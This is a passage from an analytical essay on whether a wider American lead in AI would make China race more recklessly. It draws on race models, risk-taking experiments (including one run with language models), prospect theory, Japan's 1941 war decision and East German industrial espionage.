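All these models end the race when one side wins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also considers a follower that keeps going until it has finished its own system. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. Gan takes the leader's 75 percent risk of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the technology is very dangerous by assumption.

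If both sides race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, it falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. The follower takes the full 12 months to catch up because most of its progress comes from learning from the leader.

Those figures assume that the first side to finish can shut down the other's dangerous work. After a 24-month joint pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the winner can stop the loser and 79 percent if the loser carries on to the end. A careful American victory would therefore do little to prevent a catastrophe in this scenario unless the United States could also persuade or force China to stop, or protect the world from a Chinese system that went wrong.

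If the winner can stop the loser, a wider lead helps. Halving how fast the follower learns from the leader extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses all of that time to pause, the risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. But slowing down at the wrong time can increase the risk. A rule that caps the leader's monthly risk lowers the risk from its own systems from 75 to 65 percent but raises the total risk, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems too.

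The follower in Gan's scenario races at full speed whatever the leader does, so the scenario can show how much harm a determined laggard might cause, but not whether a wider lead would make it more determined.

### Pausing from behind

A laggard that cannot win might do best to pause first. The frontrunner would then no longer fear being overtaken and could be more careful, and a laggard that is going to lose anyway would rather lose to a careful frontrunner than a hurried one. This is the most hopeful version of the discouragement claim, because the laggard stops for its own benefit, without being paid.

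The single-decision example can include this option. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and the frontrunner's system causes a disaster 20 percent of the time if the laggard keeps up the pressure, but only 5 percent of the time if the laggard pauses. The capable laggard has the same chances as in the starting position of the earlier example, and the hopeless one has the same chances as in the case where the lead also ruins the gamble. The table shows the value of each choice to the laggard, where a victory is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −1.

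| Laggard | Pause | Keep working patiently | Deploy now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable | −0.62 | −0.65 | −0.58 |
| Hopeless | −0.62 | −0.67 | −0.68 |

A laggard should pause if it has no hope of winning, but a capable one should gamble on deploying an unsafe system. Pausing is also less attractive if it wouldn't make the frontrunner more careful, or if AGI would still be useful to the laggard even if it came late.

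*Racing to Ruin* gives some theoretical support for pausing first. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the more advanced developer's progress creates risk, so a laggard's pause helps only by changing what the frontrunner does. A pause can have this effect because a developer often gains less from further progress when its rival has stopped. In one example, two evenly matched rivals may both continue until their technology reaches 3.5 on the model's scale, whereas a developer whose rival never started would stop at 1.9. But stopping is permanent in the model, whereas China could restart a paused programme as long as it kept its chips and researchers. The United States would therefore have less reason to slow down.

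Slowing down can also backfire for the laggard. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the frontrunner may wait for the laggard to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a slower laggard makes this wait longer and therefore less attractive, so the frontrunner may race instead. This gives the laggard a reason to keep racing, even though both sides would prefer to end up going slowly.

A laggard could instead agree to stay out of the race in return for some of the frontrunner's technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain. Paying the laggard money fails because the laggard can foresee that the frontrunner will stop paying once it is too far ahead to be caught. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the frontrunner breaks its promise. The bargain can survive even when neither side can fully check what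 the other is doing.

Whether the two sides can reach a deal still depends on the size of the gap. When early AI advances bring only small benefits, the frontrunner can persuade a laggard to stay out if it is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and the final prize is very valuable, the laggard must be close enough to force the frontrunner to make a deal. AI in 2026 looks more like the second case. If so, a deal would be harder to reach if the American lead grew so wide that China could no longer threaten to re-enter the race, because nothing would force the United States to keep sharing.

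## Experiments on risk-taking by those who are behind

The laggards in these models take risks only when they calculate that the risk is worth taking. Sports records and experiments show how much risk people choose to take when they are behind.

### Why a laggard may prefer a worse bet

Suppose that a race ends in a year. A steady research method produces 12 months' worth of progress in that time. An untried method produces 20 months' worth if it works, which happens one time in four, and only 4 months' worth if it fails, so its average is 8. If the frontrunner uses the steady method, these are the laggard's chances of winning:

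| Gap | Steady method | Untried method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 25% |
| 6 months | 0% | 25% |
| 10 months | 0% | 0% |

The untried method is worse on average, but it is the only way to win from six months behind. Even if it succeeds, it isn't enough to win from ten months behind.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, similarly find that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. In their model, a player's reward rises with its lead but has an upper and a lower limit. Near the lower limit, falling further behind barely reduces the reward, so a player loses little if a gamble fails. China may not be near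 such a limit if each extra month of American lead makes China less secure.

A risky option can also keep a laggard in the race. In the patent race described earlier, the slightest lead makes the rival quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds a risky move to a similar race, and a laggard that isn't far behind then stays in, hoping for a lucky jump.

The frontrunner can copy the laggard's gamble on an untried method. If the method works either for both sides or for neither, copying preserves the frontrunner's six-month lead. But a laggard that expects to be copied can go back to the steady method and win whenever the untried one fails. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the laggard uses the untried method 75 percent of the time and wins 19 percent of the races. If the two sides' attempts succeed or fail independently, those figures rise to 92 and 23 percent.

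Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied this choice with two players, in theory and in the laboratory. How much risk a player should take depended heavily on how closely the two players' luck was linked, as well as on the size of the lead, and most participants behaved roughly as the theory predicted. American and Chinese companies train similar kinds of models, so many surprises would help or hurt both. To overtake through luck, Chinese companies would probably have to bet on something that American companies were not trying.

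Most tournament studies concern risks like betting on an unusual research method, which need not endanger anyone. Cutting corners on safety almost certainly speeds up a project but may cause an accident later. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence on whether a laggard would give up safety.

### Weightlifters and professional teams

Weightlifters announce each weight before trying to lift it, so researchers can measure how much risk a lifter chooses separately from how well the lifter performs. A heavier weight scores more, but the attempt is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 lifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each lifter's choices at different ranks within one competition, so differences in ability between lifters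 do not explain the results.

Lifters took more risk when they were behind, most of all in sixth place, where they announced about 1.8 kg more than they would have in first. The extra risk declined further down the ranking, and below seventeenth place lifters chose about the same weight as a leader would. Fourth-placed lifters, who were just outside the medals, took clearly more risk than those in third.

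The extra risk was small. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each additional kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about one percentage point, so a lifter in sixth place accepted roughly two percentage points more risk of failure. Leaders were also at least 10 percent less likely than sixth-placed lifters to succeed at a given weight, probably because of the pressure.

A race between two states has only two ranks, so the distances between lifters are more useful here than their ranks. Lifters who were close to the rival above and far from the one below added 1.2 kg. Those who were far from the rival above and close to the one below chose 1.2 kg less, presumably to protect their rank. Lifters far from both made no significant change. China resembles this last group if it is far behind the United States and has no close rival below it, but only 1 percent of the observations came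 from this group.

Other professionals have not shown the same pattern. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* used a natural experiment in which some teams began at a disadvantage, and found no support for the prediction that trailing teams take more risk in the final stage.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested corner-cutting more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online, and each person played a company in a technology race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

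Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. If both players chose the safe option, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe option, each earned 2. If only one chose the unsafe option, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which was split equally if the players tied.

At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. Both players in a pair faced the same maximum, but it differed between groups. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis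 covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. The first was that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The second was that people's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose unsafe development. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it was the only group whose behavior clearly differed.

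The table compares people's choices with the main version of Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. The theoretical figures come from a later study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, for which Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in theory | Unsafe choices by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
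| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

At the highest risk level, people chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though a winner who did so had about a 50 percent chance of losing everything. In theory, that risk should have almost eliminated unsafe development. The model matched their behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread. This is a reason to be cautious about the sharp thresholds in the race models, where a small change in risk can switch a laggard from waiting to gambling.

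### Did being behind make people less safe?

After their registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If a player had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the opponent would raise the player's chance of choosing unsafe on the next move from, for example, 50 percent to about 65 percent (a coefficient of 0.607).

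Their evidence about the gap is weaker. Each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296, which would lower a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 43 percent. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move (p = 0.113). The coefficient also applies only when both players chose safe in the previous round, and the effect in other cases is a sum of the regression's coefficients.

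| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step ahead | A 50% chance of an unsafe choice becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the opponent unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with more unsafe development. When the regression estimates a single effect of being ahead for all rounds, that effect is slightly positive and could be due to chance. The data therefore support a weaker conclusion than the paper's title. People who were behind were less safe in some situations, but not in general.

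The true effect of being behind could still be larger than these figures suggest. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so people who prefer them tend to get ahead. This makes leaders look reckless even if being ahead makes each person more careful. Including the first move in the analysis partly corrects for this, since it shows who was inclined to take risks from the start. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent races.

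The effects of the opponent's last move and of the gap are also hard to separate. A player who chooses safe while the opponent chooses unsafe loses half a step to the opponent, so a player who then chooses unsafe might be imitating the opponent or trying to catch up. If players are mostly imitating, Chinese laboratories would respond more to evidence that American ones were skipping safety tests than to the size of the American lead.

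### Risks that the loser escapes

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose unsafe development without risk. Switching from safe to unsafe earned that player 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did. People who were behind may therefore have made some of their unsafe choices for the extra earnings rather than out of fear of losing or hope of catching up.

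Under the 90 percent maximum, losing could be better than winning. Suppose one player always chooses unsafe, while the other starts with safe and then copies the first. The second player finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 units on average, with no risk. The winner collects 118.4 units if all goes well but keeps them only one time in ten, for an average of 11.8. No government would expect to end up better off by narrowly losing an AI race.

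This rule matches the Armstrong model, in which only the winner builds anything dangerous, but not the case Stafford and colleagues warn about, where a laggard deploys an unsafe system while still behind. In the experiment such a laggard faces no danger, so the results provide little evidence about whether the danger would deter it.

A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Part of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other countries, so a government would have less reason to be careful than these players had. But the players had no reason to fear their opponent's recklessness, whereas the Chinese government might hold back if it thought more pressure would make American developers less careful too.

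The gaps were also small. Both players started level, and even if one always chose unsafe and the other always chose safe, they would be only 4.5 steps apart after nine rounds. A player who was behind could never catch an opponent who kept choosing unsafe, because no option was faster. The experiment therefore had no equivalent of the lucky breakthrough that makes a gamble attractive to a laggard, or of a one- or two-year lead that exists before the laggard decides.

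This evidence justifies only a small adjustment for the gap itself when forecasting how much China will cut corners. A laggard that is close behind probably takes somewhat more risk than it would if level. The results for weightlifters and online players give little reason to expect risk-taking to keep rising as the gap grows. But these competitors had little to lose compared with what a state might lose, so China could respond more strongly than they did.

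### The same game with language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race. They first repeated the analysis of the human data and got almost identical coefficients. The language models behaved very differently from one another. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds for some of the players. The other two columns show how much the opponent's last move and the gap each contributed to a statistical model's predictions of the player's later choices.

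| Player | Unsafe choices | Reliance on opponent's last move | Reliance on gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk much more strongly than people did. It made almost no safe choices when the maximum risk was lowest and almost no unsafe ones when it was highest.

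Being behind had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When its instructions described a company executive who liked risk, the figures were 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably arose because unsafe players moved into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85 percent of the time in any position.

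Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap never had an effect that large. Pham and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. An analyst using a language model to simulate China's response to an American lead could therefore get a cautious or a reckless rival by changing the model or a sentence in its instructions.

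## Why political leaders gamble when their state is losing ground

Unlike weightlifters or online players, leaders of a state that is losing ground may lose their office, their country's standing or their lives, and some have made bets that looked absurd to their enemies. Political scientists offer two explanations. The leader may calculate correctly but care more about staying in power than about the national interest, or may put the nation first but judge losses in a way that makes a bad bet attractive. A frontrunner that wants to prevent a gamble would need a different policy for each case.

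### When any defeat costs the leader's job

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bad bet because it is the only chance left to avoid a loss. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied the idea to heads of state who know much more than their citizens about how a foreign intervention is going.

Suppose a war is going badly. The leader can settle for a moderate defeat, worth −40 to the country, or escalate. Escalation has a 20 percent chance of victory, worth 0, and an 80 percent chance of heavy defeat, worth −100. The leader always loses office after a heavy defeat. The table compares a leader who would also lose office after a moderate defeat with one who would have a 70 percent chance of keeping it.

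| Choice | Average result for the country | Insecure leader's chance of staying | Secure leader's chance of staying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settle | −40 | 0% | 70% |
| Escalate | −80 | 20% | 20% |

Escalating is twice as bad for the country as settling, but the insecure leader does it anyway because a heavy defeat would be no worse for that leader than a moderate one. The secure leader settles. A leader who cares only about staying in office gambles whenever the chance that the gamble succeeds is higher than the chance of staying in office after a moderate defeat.

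In Downs and Rocke's model the trouble comes from citizens who cannot see what their leader knows. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, get the same behaviour when everyone knows everything. Their leader needs the support of more than half of *n* people, and each supports the leader with a probability *s* that rises with the result of the conflict. The leader's chance of staying in office is roughly

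Φ(√n × (s − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 200 supporters, a result that gives *s* = 0.4 leaves the leader an 8 percent chance. A gamble that produces *s* = 0.6 two times in three, and no support otherwise, has the same average result but raises the chance to 61 percent. A leader already heading for *s* = 0.6 has a 92 percent chance and should avoid risk, since an even bet between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut it to 54 percent. These leaders have no taste for danger. The way they keep their jobs makes them reckless when they are losing and careful when they are winning.

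Goemans and Fey trace this reasoning in Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the First World War. German officials doubted that they could fight on past the end of that year. They had refused political reform and planned instead to reward the working class with conquered land and money from the defeated countries, so they expected a revolution if peace brought no gains. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparation and the removal of Prussia's "military caste". British leaders could reward workers by extending the vote, which they did in 1918, so their political survival depended less on the peace terms.

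Britain knew that the submarine campaign was likely and still chose not to offer terms that might have prevented it. In the model, the side that is ahead makes an acceptable offer only if the result matters more to its own supporters than to the other side's. A frontrunner may therefore see a gamble coming and let it happen because it would have to concede too much to prevent it. The German case shows that the mechanism can operate, which is all Goemans and Fey set out to show, but not how often it does. German leaders also had patriotic reasons to fear defeat, which are hard to separate in the record from fear for their own positions.

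### When a certain loss feels worse than a risky one

Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They feel losses more keenly than equal gains (loss aversion). Each further unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before, so losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) the value of a result *x* is

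x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

A sure loss of 50 is then worth about −70. An even chance of losing 100 or nothing is worth about −65, so a person with these values takes the gamble, although both options lose 50 on average. Now suppose the person had already accepted losing 100. Measured from that loss, the sure option is a gain of 50, worth about 31, and the gamble is an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing, worth about 29. The person now chooses the sure option, although only the reference point has changed.

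The gamble is more attractive because a second 50 of loss hurts less than the first. Popular accounts attribute this kind of risk-taking to loss aversion, the 2.25 in the formula, but when both options are losses the 2.25 multiplies both, so it cannot affect the choice between them.

People also give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, which makes a slim hope of escaping a loss more attractive. Tversky and Kahneman found that people avoid risk when a loss is improbable and seek it when a loss is very probable. A Chinese leader who thought defeat in the AI race unlikely might therefore give something up to make it less likely still, while one who thought it almost certain might take a gamble that would probably fail. Advocates of the discouragement claim want Chinese leaders to be certain that they will lose, but according to prospect theory, that is when people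 take the most risks.

Foreign policy scholars have used the theory widely. McDermott (1998), in *Risk-taking in international politics*, applied it to American decisions including the attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 and the response to the Suez crisis of 1956. Taliaferro (2004) argues in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* that great powers make risky interventions in places that don't threaten their homelands because their leaders want to avoid losing relative power, status or prestige. These leaders often persist as losses mount, and take further risks against other great powers to keep a failing intervention going. An American lead in AI would threaten China's power and status long before it threatened Chinese territory.

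### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 its troops occupied the south of French Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets in response. President Roosevelt wanted to keep selling Japan some oil because he thought a complete cut-off would provoke an attack, but hawkish officials refused every export licence. Japan lost about 80 percent of its oil supply and had stocks for 18 to 24 months of normal use. In return for restoring trade, the United States wanted Japan to withdraw its forces from both Indochina and China. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts American industry at ten times the size of Japan's.

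Japanese leaders knew that they could not conquer the United States. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, nevertheless considers the decision rational. Officials debated it at 56 conferences between April and December, and compared two alternatives that they hated. They expected their navy to fall from 70 percent of American tonnage in 1941 to 30 percent in 1944, so delay made war less promising, which is the usual reasoning behind a preventive war. They had a plan of sorts, which was to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the Pacific islands and inflict such heavy losses at each one that the Americans would settle. They also turned down other gambles. In July, some officials wanted to join Germany's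 attack on the Soviet Union, but the conference decided to wait. There is also little sign that the pressure clouded their thinking. *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War* (Levi and Tetlock, 1980) compared policymakers' statements from early and late in the crisis and found only weak evidence that their reasoning had become simpler.

Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, used prospect theory to interpret the same kind of record. They coded transcripts of the leaders' discussions and found that how risky a recommendation was varied systematically with the reference point behind it. The group came to see itself as choosing between losses, and chose war to escape a loss it regarded as certain.

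Kobayashi (小林, 2025) accepts this conclusion in *プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦*, an article on prospect theory and the war decision in the journal of Japan's naval staff college. But Kobayashi thinks that Levi and Whyte left out the hardest part, which is explaining why withdrawal from China looked almost as bad as defeat by the United States. A calculating army would have withdrawn, because defeat would bring immense destruction and the loss of China anyway.

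Some arithmetic supports Kobayashi on this. In the example, a leader must choose between a certain loss and a war that ends in either a larger loss or none. The table shows the highest chance of defeat the leader would accept, first when choices are based on average losses and then when they follow the 1992 version of prospect theory.

| Certain loss as a share of the loss in defeat | Comparing averages | Prospect theory, true probabilities | Prospect theory, distorted probabilities |
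| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 98% |

How bad withdrawal seemed compared with defeat (the table's rows) affects the decision to fight far more than the leader's psychology does (the columns). If withdrawal had seemed only a quarter as bad as defeat, neither kind of leader would have fought without about a 75% chance of winning. If it had seemed nine-tenths as bad, even a leader with no psychological quirks would have fought with a 10% chance. Those quirks make a leader slightly more reckless when the position is nearly hopeless.

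Kobayashi attributes the value the army placed on China to the army's ambitions and resentments. Army planners had looked to Manchuria for raw materials since the 1910s. When Manchuria did not supply enough, they pushed into northern China, and when that led to a war they could not finish, they committed more troops. In 1938 the General Staff planned to start reducing its forces if the war was not over by 1940, but commanders in China objected and the General Staff gave way. Military spending rose from 11 percent of the government's budget in 1936 to 40 percent in 1940. Many officers also resented a 1924 American law that in effect barred Japanese immigrants, and an international order they thought the United States and Britain ran for their own benefit.

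At a conference on 5 November 1941, the prime minister, General Hideki Tojo, argued against withdrawing from China by pointing out that Japan had already sent a million men there, suffered more than a hundred thousand deaths, endured four years of hardship and spent tens of billions of yen. No decision in 1941 could recover any of that, so a leader comparing future results should have ignored it. This is the best evidence that the army's leaders were measuring losses from a reference point. But the oil stocks and tonnage figures would have worried even a government that considered only future results. So would the fear, stated in a paper for the conference of 6 September, that the Americans would answer each concession with further demands, so that withdrawing from China would lead to more losses.

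Fear for their own positions probably influenced the leaders too. Officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and two former prime ministers in 1936, so a minister who proposed a retreat had reason to fear for his life as well as his office. The decision also rested partly on mistakes. Japan could have attacked only the British and Dutch colonies, where the oil was, and Roosevelt doubted that Congress would go to war over them. Record finds no sign that Japanese leaders understood this. Many of them also believed that Americans were too soft for a long war.

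Because so many causes pushed Japan toward war in 1941, the case cannot show which theory is better. It does show that leaders may fight even when they know how large the gap is. Americans had counted on such leaders not to fight. Dean Acheson, who helped tighten the embargo, thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack to end in anything but disaster.

### How far prospect theory can explain states

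An analyst who already knows what leaders chose can usually find a reference point that explains the choice. Levi and Whyte measure Japan's losses from the Asian empire it hoped to build, while Kobayashi measures them from what it held in November 1941. If Japan's leaders had chosen peace, someone could have used its position before 1937 as the reference point and explained that leaving China was no great loss. Barberis, reviewing prospect theory's use in economics, also describes difficulties in applying it, even though economists can measure gains and losses in money.

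Levi and Whyte partly avoid this problem because they compared statements within one group. If speakers with different reference points recommended different amounts of risk, the finding does not depend on knowing that Japan went to war. But a speaker who already wanted war had good reason to describe peace as a loss, so the recommendation may have shaped the reference point. The better remedy is to identify the reference point from documents written before the decision, and then use it to predict the decision. Kobayashi partly does this by starting with the army's plans of the 1910s, although he too knew the result. He also says that gains and losses were easier to tell apart for Japan in 1941 than for, say, Germany before the First World War.

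The experiments behind the theory used small sums or imaginary choices, whereas a government in a crisis may have no safe option at all. Japan's "certain" loss, for example, was a guess about what the Americans would demand next. The effect seems to persist when the subject is serious, at least in hypothetical choices. In a 1982 experiment that Kobayashi describes, far more people chose an operation when they heard that 90 percent of patients survived it than when they heard that 10 percent died. Still, nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether the effect holds for real leaders, and the exact numbers in the table above are not estimates for them.

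Prospect theory describes how individuals decide, but governments decide in groups. The political scientist Jack Levy, whose 1997 critique Kobayashi draws on, pointed out that no accepted version of the theory covers groups. Kobayashi replies by treating the Japanese army as a single decision-maker, since its officers thought alike and its refusal to leave China ruled out a deal. He also cites research in which groups that failed to notice an early mistake stuck to it more stubbornly than individuals did. But a group can also gamble without any of its members wanting to. The army regarded war with the United States as the navy's business, and saw no need to examine whether Japan could win as long as the navy did not say outright that victory was impossible. If a Chinese decision on AI were split among the Party, the armed forces and the companies, each might likewise assume that another had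 checked the risks.

### What Chinese leaders would count as a loss

Whether losing an AI race would threaten Chinese leaders' hold on office depends mostly on what losing means. They face no national election and need the support of a much smaller group of senior Party and military figures. Trailing by a year in the best chatbots would hardly weaken that support. They could also point to other successes, much as Lloyd George could offer the vote. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could make large productivity gains by putting AI into its leading industries even if its best models lag. In the first table, such leaders count as secure and settle rather than gamble.

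China's leaders would count as insecure if the winner used AI to remove the Communist Party from power, or set terms that the Party believed would lead to its removal. The two American offers therefore differ greatly. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would raise a Chinese leader's chance of surviving defeat, if the leader believed it. Amodei's offer comes with support for promoting democracy, so it resembles Lloyd George's terms of 1916, which required the German leadership to give up what it was fighting to keep. Leaders in that position might deploy an unsafe system at odds that would make no sense for the country, because they would weigh their own loss from defeat instead of the country's.

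Prospect theory's prediction depends on which gap Chinese leaders regard as normal. Suppose steady work would leave China nine months behind, while a crash programme would give it an even chance of drawing level or ending up 18 months behind. The 1992 formula gives the following values.

| Reference point | Steady work | Crash programme | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity with the United States | −15.6 | −14.3 | Gamble |
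| Today's gap of nine months | 0 | −4.3 | Steady work |
| An expected gap of 18 months | 6.9 | 6.4 | Steady work |

Leaders who had got used to being nine months behind would not gamble to catch up. But if an American project then pushed the gap towards 24 months, they would face a 15-month loss from their reference point, and gambling would become attractive. So a widening gap can provoke risk-taking that a stable gap of the same size would not. A slow increase might give them time to adjust, although the theory includes no estimate of how long that takes. Japan's army came to regard Manchuria as its own within a few years and never accepted giving it up. The small gap in recent test scores could have a similar effect if officials in Beijing now see near-equality as something they have and could lose.

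Regime survival is the hardest reference point to work with. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports a Chinese colleague's view that the government is very worried about the social and political disruption AI could cause. A leadership that judged everything by whether its rule would survive would see both American dominance and a reckless AI programme as dangers. It would have no safe choice, and might well prefer a slower race for both sides. Concern for regime survival could explain why the government tries to control AI at home, but so could an ordinary wish for order.

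To decide between these reference points, we would need to know what Chinese leaders say to one another, and no outsider has transcripts like those from 1941. Kai He has applied prospect theory to China's policy on Taiwan and its territorial dispute with Japan in the East China Sea, but both concern land. Simulations with language models cannot replace the transcripts. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that prospect theory often predicts the choices such models make, so a simulated leader might gamble when losing only because the model does.

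If Chinese leaders do think this way, one part of Aschenbrenner's bargain will be harder for them to accept than it looks. They would see giving up China's own superintelligence projects as a loss and the promised share of the benefits as a gain. With the 1992 values, the gain would have to be about two and a half times as large as the loss for the exchange to seem even to them.

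## Theft and copying as answers to a wider lead

A laggard that turns down a deal and doubts its own research can still steal or copy the frontrunner's work. A wider lead makes this more attractive because there is more to take. The laggard may then cut its research budget, as the discouragement claim predicts, without making the lead any safer.

### Why copying pays better from further behind

Suppose a laggard must spend 1 unit of money on research to close the gap by one month. A spying operation costs 3 units and has a 30 percent chance of bringing the laggard level with the frontrunner.

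| Gap | Average gain from one operation | Cost per month gained by spying | Cost per month gained by research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.9 months | 3.3 | 1 |
| 10 months | 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 24 months | 7.2 months | 0.4 | 1 |

If the gap grows from 3 months to 24, a laggard that watches its costs will move money from its laboratories to its spies.

Following can also be cheaper than leading without any theft. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Controls that raise the cost therefore only delay followers. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a model of the chip makers Intel and AMD in which the further a company's products are behind the best one, the more easily it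 improves them. The model can explain how AMD sometimes took the lead while investing much less than Intel, but only if AMD was also almost twice as efficient at innovation. That estimate doesn't show how much of AMD's progress came from copying.

Copying also limits how large a lead can become. Economists often model this by giving the laggard an imitation rate. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021), for example, gives the laggard a fixed chance of moving up a step without doing any research. In a simple variant, the frontrunner makes *s* units of progress a month, the laggard makes *v* through its own research, and copying closes a share *h* of the gap each month. The gap stops growing when it reaches (*s* − *v*)/*h*. Dividing that by *s* gives the laggard's delay in months.

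| Case | *s* | *v* | *h* | Gap in capability | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position | 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 10 | 10 months |
| Frontrunner doubles its speed | 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 30 | 15 months |
| Laggard stops its own research | 1 | 0 | 5% | 20 | 20 months |
| Frontrunner halves copying | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 20 | 20 months |

When the frontrunner doubles its speed, the gap in capability triples but the delay grows by only half. The delay would never exceed 1/*h*, or 20 months, however fast the frontrunner went. With these illustrative numbers, speed alone would not get an American project to the top of Anthropic's target range of 12 to 24 months, so it would have to make copying harder. A real gap would also fluctuate more than this formula implies. *Innovation and imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) finds that when innovation and imitation both depend on luck, the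 distance between the best and worst firms can occasionally become large.

### What East Germany gained from spying

East Germany's industrial espionage left better data than the more famous Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied what East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without this espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), gives more detail on the 189,725 items in the archive, most of which they could match to industries.

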